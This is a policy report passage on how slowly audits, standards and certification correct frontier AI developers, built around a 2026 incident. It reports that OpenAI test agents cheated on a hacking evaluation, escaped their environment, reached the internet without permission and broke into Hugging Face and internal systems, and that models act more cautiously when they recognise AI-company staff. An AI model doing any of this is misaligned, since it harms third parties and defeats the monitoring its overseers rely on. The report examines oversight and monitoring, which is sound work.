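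With only a handful of frontier developers, it will be hard to tell from the number of catastrophes whether certification works. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be 37%. If certification halved each developer's risk, that chance would rise to 61%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that certification worked, and evaluators would need to study more frequent events, such as agents leaving their test environments or safeguards failing in routine tests.

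In other respects, having few developers could help. The nuclear institute had few members, and each could see that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. King and Lenox found that large, well-known firms were especially likely to join Responsible Care, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The same is probably true of OpenAI or Google. But King and Lenox point out that an industry can protect its reputation by changing public opinion instead of its conduct. American nuclear operators faced limited competition, whereas frontier developers cite competition as a reason to loosen their rules.

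The gains from ISO 14001 may be harder to reproduce at frontier AI developers. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the standard helps partly by making managers aware of legal duties they had overlooked. Certification could well do the same at a hospital or a small software company that has just started using AI. A frontier developer with a large legal department is less likely to break a rule out of ignorance, and more likely to face a conflict between a safeguard and a release date. An outside auditor can document that conflict, but the older studies give little reason to expect the audit alone to change the company's decision.

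Illinois could produce better evidence when its compulsory audits begin in January 2028. If the state collected standardised reports of incidents and failed safeguards during 2027, it would have a baseline for each developer. Developers just below the $500 million revenue threshold could be an imperfect comparison group if they filed the same reports.

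## How quickly correction reaches AI developers

The first compulsory audits in Illinois start in January 2028, and by then frontier developers will probably have replaced every model they sell today. Even a strict audit achieves little if the developer has already moved on to other models.

Delay causes trouble in any feedback loop. Suppose a thermostat gets its temperature readings an hour late. On a cold morning it leaves the heating on for an hour after the room is warm enough, and later leaves it off for an hour after the room has become too cold. The room is usually at the wrong temperature, even though the thermometer is accurate and the heating works.

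A correction that reaches an AI developer late can come after the harm or address a problem that has since changed. If a company runs 1,000 AI agents and doubles that number every four months, a rule that takes a year to write will apply to 8,000 agents. By then the agents may also be doing work the drafters never considered.

### Four sources of delay

Someone has to notice a problem, people have to agree on a rule about it, an auditor or official has to check whether an AI developer follows the rule, and the developer has to change its conduct. When these steps happen one after another, their delays add up. Halving a six-week audit saves three weeks, which hardly matters if the rule took three years to write.

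The delay from periodic checks is easy to calculate. A problem that begins at a random moment between two yearly audits goes unnoticed for six months on average, if the next audit is certain to find it. With quarterly tests the average is six weeks. But auditors who sample records can miss things. In the invented audit of Tarnbrook, they had a 39% chance of missing the absent assessments, and if every yearly audit had that chance of failure, the average wait would be almost 14 months:

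average wait = half an interval + (chance of missing ÷ chance of finding) × one interval = 6 + (0.39 ÷ 0.61) × 12 ≈ 13.7 months

### How many models appear between two checks

Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, so suppose its yearly surveillance audits take place each January. Tech Jacks Solutions counts seven Anthropic models released between 24 November 2025 and 9 June 2026, six of them in 2026. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Its release notes for September list Opus 5.5 on the 22nd and Sonnet 5.5 on the 28th. Fable 5.1 was already out by then, since the notes compare Opus 5.5 with it. Haiku 5.5 followed on 7 October, according to claudefa.st's *Every Claude Model*, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

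| Interval | Anthropic models released in it |
|---|---|
| Between yearly audits (January to early December 2026) | At least 13 |
| Between quarterly retests (1 July to 1 October 2026) | At least 4 |
| While CEN and CENELEC produced EN 18286 (May 2023 to July 2026) | More than 20 |

At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about 45 models in the time that EN 18286 took.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and some of the other releases are mainly cheaper versions. EN 18286 also covers how a company organises its work, and good advice on that doesn't go out of date with every new model. The counts matter more for an AIUC-1 certificate, which covers an agent whose model may have changed several times since the last quarterly test.

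In another way the counts are too low, because they leave out models that a company uses only internally. One of these models did most of the damage in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and others on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how capable the models were.

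OpenAI had its first warnings about eight weeks before it told the public. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the message board and decided that the test could continue.

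Hugging Face noticed the intruders in July, stopped them and announced the break-in. OpenAI, whose security team had also spotted the activity, confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. The main responses followed over the next four and a half months:

| Date in 2026 | Days after 21 July | Response | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 28 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and plans to revise its safety framework | The company |
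| 24 August | 34 | News breaks that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI | A state investigation |
| 26 August | 36 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR an independent investigation | The company, under public pressure |
| 20 September | 61 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October | The company, after another model reached the internet |
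| 29 September | 70 | Six companies sign the White House accord | The White House and the companies |
| 16 November | 118 | California sues OpenAI | Consumer-protection and nuisance law |
| 18 November | 120 | OpenAI describes its revised process for managing risk | The company |
| 4 December | 136 | Bloomberg reports that the European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | The EU AI Act |

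None of these responses began with a standard, a certificate or government guidance. OpenAI doesn't list an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a certification body may have had none to suspend. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, says that ISO 42001 informed the company's approach to risk. But the framework mainly covers released models, and includes internal ones only "in some cases".

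The closest thing to a standard in the timeline is OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When OpenAI explained its August pause, it cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach that threshold. The rule helped to slow Astra down but came too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company has placed at the Critical level. That announcement came on 1 September, six weeks after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done.

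Publicity made a difference. Fortune reported in late July that security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry were pressing OpenAI to explain what had happened. California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, so without Hugging Face's announcement the public might have learned about it much later, or never.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to act quickly. According to Sabin, its agents broke into some of the company's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, which may be why the company responded so much faster than anyone else. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme likewise seem to have done more about accidents at their own plants than about pollution. We shouldn't expect an AI developer to react within a month to a harm that falls entirely on other people.

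### Where the time went

The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, as intended. The delay came after the alert, because staff had to decide what it meant and the test continued unless they saw a need to stop it.

OpenAI has since reversed that default. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the responsible teams are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Had the pause rule applied in June, the staff on call might still have dismissed the alert, but they would have had to justify continuing rather than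 stopping.

Some changes in conduct take longer. OpenAI restricted what its research models could do right after the break-in, but a month later many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for more secure environments. Sabin also reports that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. A company can disconnect a model from the internet in an afternoon, but it may have to change its training methods to remove a learned behavior, and new models can learn the same behavior in the meantime.

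The outside investigation was quick by the standards of auditing. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published their findings 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. METR wants similar investigations after other incidents. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, which would trace the behaviour to its causes in training, could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

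Agreement on shared rules has taken the longest and isn't finished. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Stan, the signatories' minimum internal standards are due on 31 January 2027, more than six months after the disclosure.

### Continuous monitoring

The obvious way to detect problems sooner is to stop waiting for the next audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose different schedules for things that change at different speeds:

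- Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth from time to time.
- A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.
- Software would continuously watch whatever changes fastest, such as a system's settings and how it responds to users.

This division of labour is sensible because a company's board may work in much the same way for a year, while an engineer can change a filter in an afternoon.

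False alarms are a problem for continuous monitoring. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff then receive about 300 false alarms a month and have to find any real break-in among them. People who have dismissed 150 harmless alerts may well dismiss the next one, like nurses who stop responding to a sepsis warning system. OpenAI's new monitoring is designed to reduce this problem by passing suspicious cases from simple detectors to more thorough ones that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

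It also matters who sees the results. Internal monitoring can help a company make decisions faster while leaving outsiders unaware that something is wrong. In November OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed something similar in September.

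Assessors already based at an AI company don't have to spend weeks negotiating access after an incident, but they may lose some independence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that embedded auditors will befriend staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

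Chiodo also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. I think this favours embedding, despite Chiodo's own doubts about it. An outsider who knew the staff on call might have heard about the June alert over lunch, but probably wouldn't have found it in a yearly sample of the records. Back-checks by a second team could make up for some of the lost independence.

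### Retesting when a model changes

A rule could require tests when the product changes instead of on set dates, but it would be hard to decide which changes count. Even a limited audit at AAL-1 takes a few weeks. If each audit took three weeks, thirteen releases would take an audit team 39 weeks of the year, not including any work on internal models or changes to safeguards.

Testing should presumably depend on what has changed. A cheaper version of an existing model might need only a day of automated tests, while a model with new abilities or access to new tools would need a full review. But companies would then have a reason to call a change minor. At Tarnbrook, all four releases that escaped assessment had been labelled a "small update" by an engineer. An auditor should therefore check a sample of the changes that the company decided not to retest.

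Public release also can't be the only trigger for a review, because that rule would have missed the research prototype. A better rule would require a review whenever a developer gives a much more capable model access to tools or switches off its safeguards for a test.

Slower development would also help, because it would leave more time between models for correction to reach developers. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's August pause. She argued that pacing should mean giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety requirements, whether they choose to or have to, rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios adds that nothing guarantees developers will take that time, and that market pressure will affect how long the pauses last. After the two-week pause ended, OpenAI kept on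 hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A competitor that hadn't just had a break-in would have found that harder to justify to its investors.

### Incident reports that trigger revisions

Most standards bodies review a standard every several years, whatever happens in the meantime. They could instead promise to reopen it after certain incidents. For example, a standard on test environments might give the committee 30 days to decide whether to amend the text each time a developer reports that an agent escaped from one.

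OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, recommends agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as models become more capable. After the break-in, the company has an interest in being seen to support regulation, but the advice is good.

How quickly correction reaches AI developers depends on incident reports that arrive early and cover near misses. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says that California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policies, and that the state needs to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. That would require a lower reporting threshold than the law now sets, and enough staff to pick out the few reports that matter.

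A committee that reacts to every incident can also overcorrect. After a famous break-in, it might add ten network security requirements and neglect a slower problem, such as a model that gives bad medical advice. The thermostat in the example has the same fault, because it responds fully to each reading even though the situation may already have changed. A deadline for a decision is therefore safer than a deadline for a new rule, since the committee can decide to change nothing.

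### Stating outcomes and leaving methods open

Rules also last longer if they describe a result instead of a technique. A rule that requires developers to isolate agents with a particular program becomes useless as soon as someone finds a security flaw in it. A rule that bars agents from reaching the internet from a test without permission, and requires the company to be able to stop any test within five minutes, would still make sense for next year's models. Developers could also start working toward it while engineers argued about the best method.

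The White House accord already contains an outcome rule, which requires signatories to ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Such a rule is quick to write but hard to check. An auditor can time how long a company takes to stop a test, but can't directly check that no agent will ever escape. The only certain evidence is an escape, which comes too late. Some of the time saved in drafting is therefore lost to arguments about evidence.

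Auditors therefore need agreed methods, but these can go in a separate document that experts update more often. A committee could keep the requirement for ten years and replace the list of acceptable tests every six months.

### The danger of writing rules too soon

This report has so far assumed that faster rules are better. The main argument against this is that an early rule may make a bad practice permanent, because companies build their systems around it, auditors learn to check for it, and a certificate or legal protection rewards companies for not changing.

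Before the break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on training runs for its most advanced models and on staff use of those models, which it considered the highest risks. It did not monitor every run that used tools. If a standards committee had adopted this approach as best practice in the spring of 2026, companies could have earned a certificate for monitoring the wrong activity, and a developer that monitored everything would have spent more to earn the same certificate.

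Methods of testing become outdated in the same way. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that models answer somewhat differently depending on who they think is asking, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. A 2025 rule requiring auditors to search a model's reasoning for such signs would have been reasonable at the time, but by late 2026 it would have given false reassurance.

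These examples are good reasons to be careful about what a rule fixes in place, but weaker reasons to delay making one. Companies followed their own practices while there was no standard. OpenAI changed its monitoring only after a break-in, and waiting for more evidence of that kind would mean waiting for more break-ins.

Some rules are also unlikely to do harm even if we turn out to be wrong about the technology. Examples are requirements that developers keep records of what their agents do, report escapes, let investigators in, and be able to stop a test. But a required score on a particular test, or a list of the runs that a company must monitor, could easily be wrong within a year. A standards body could make such details expire after twelve months unless its committee reviews and renews them.
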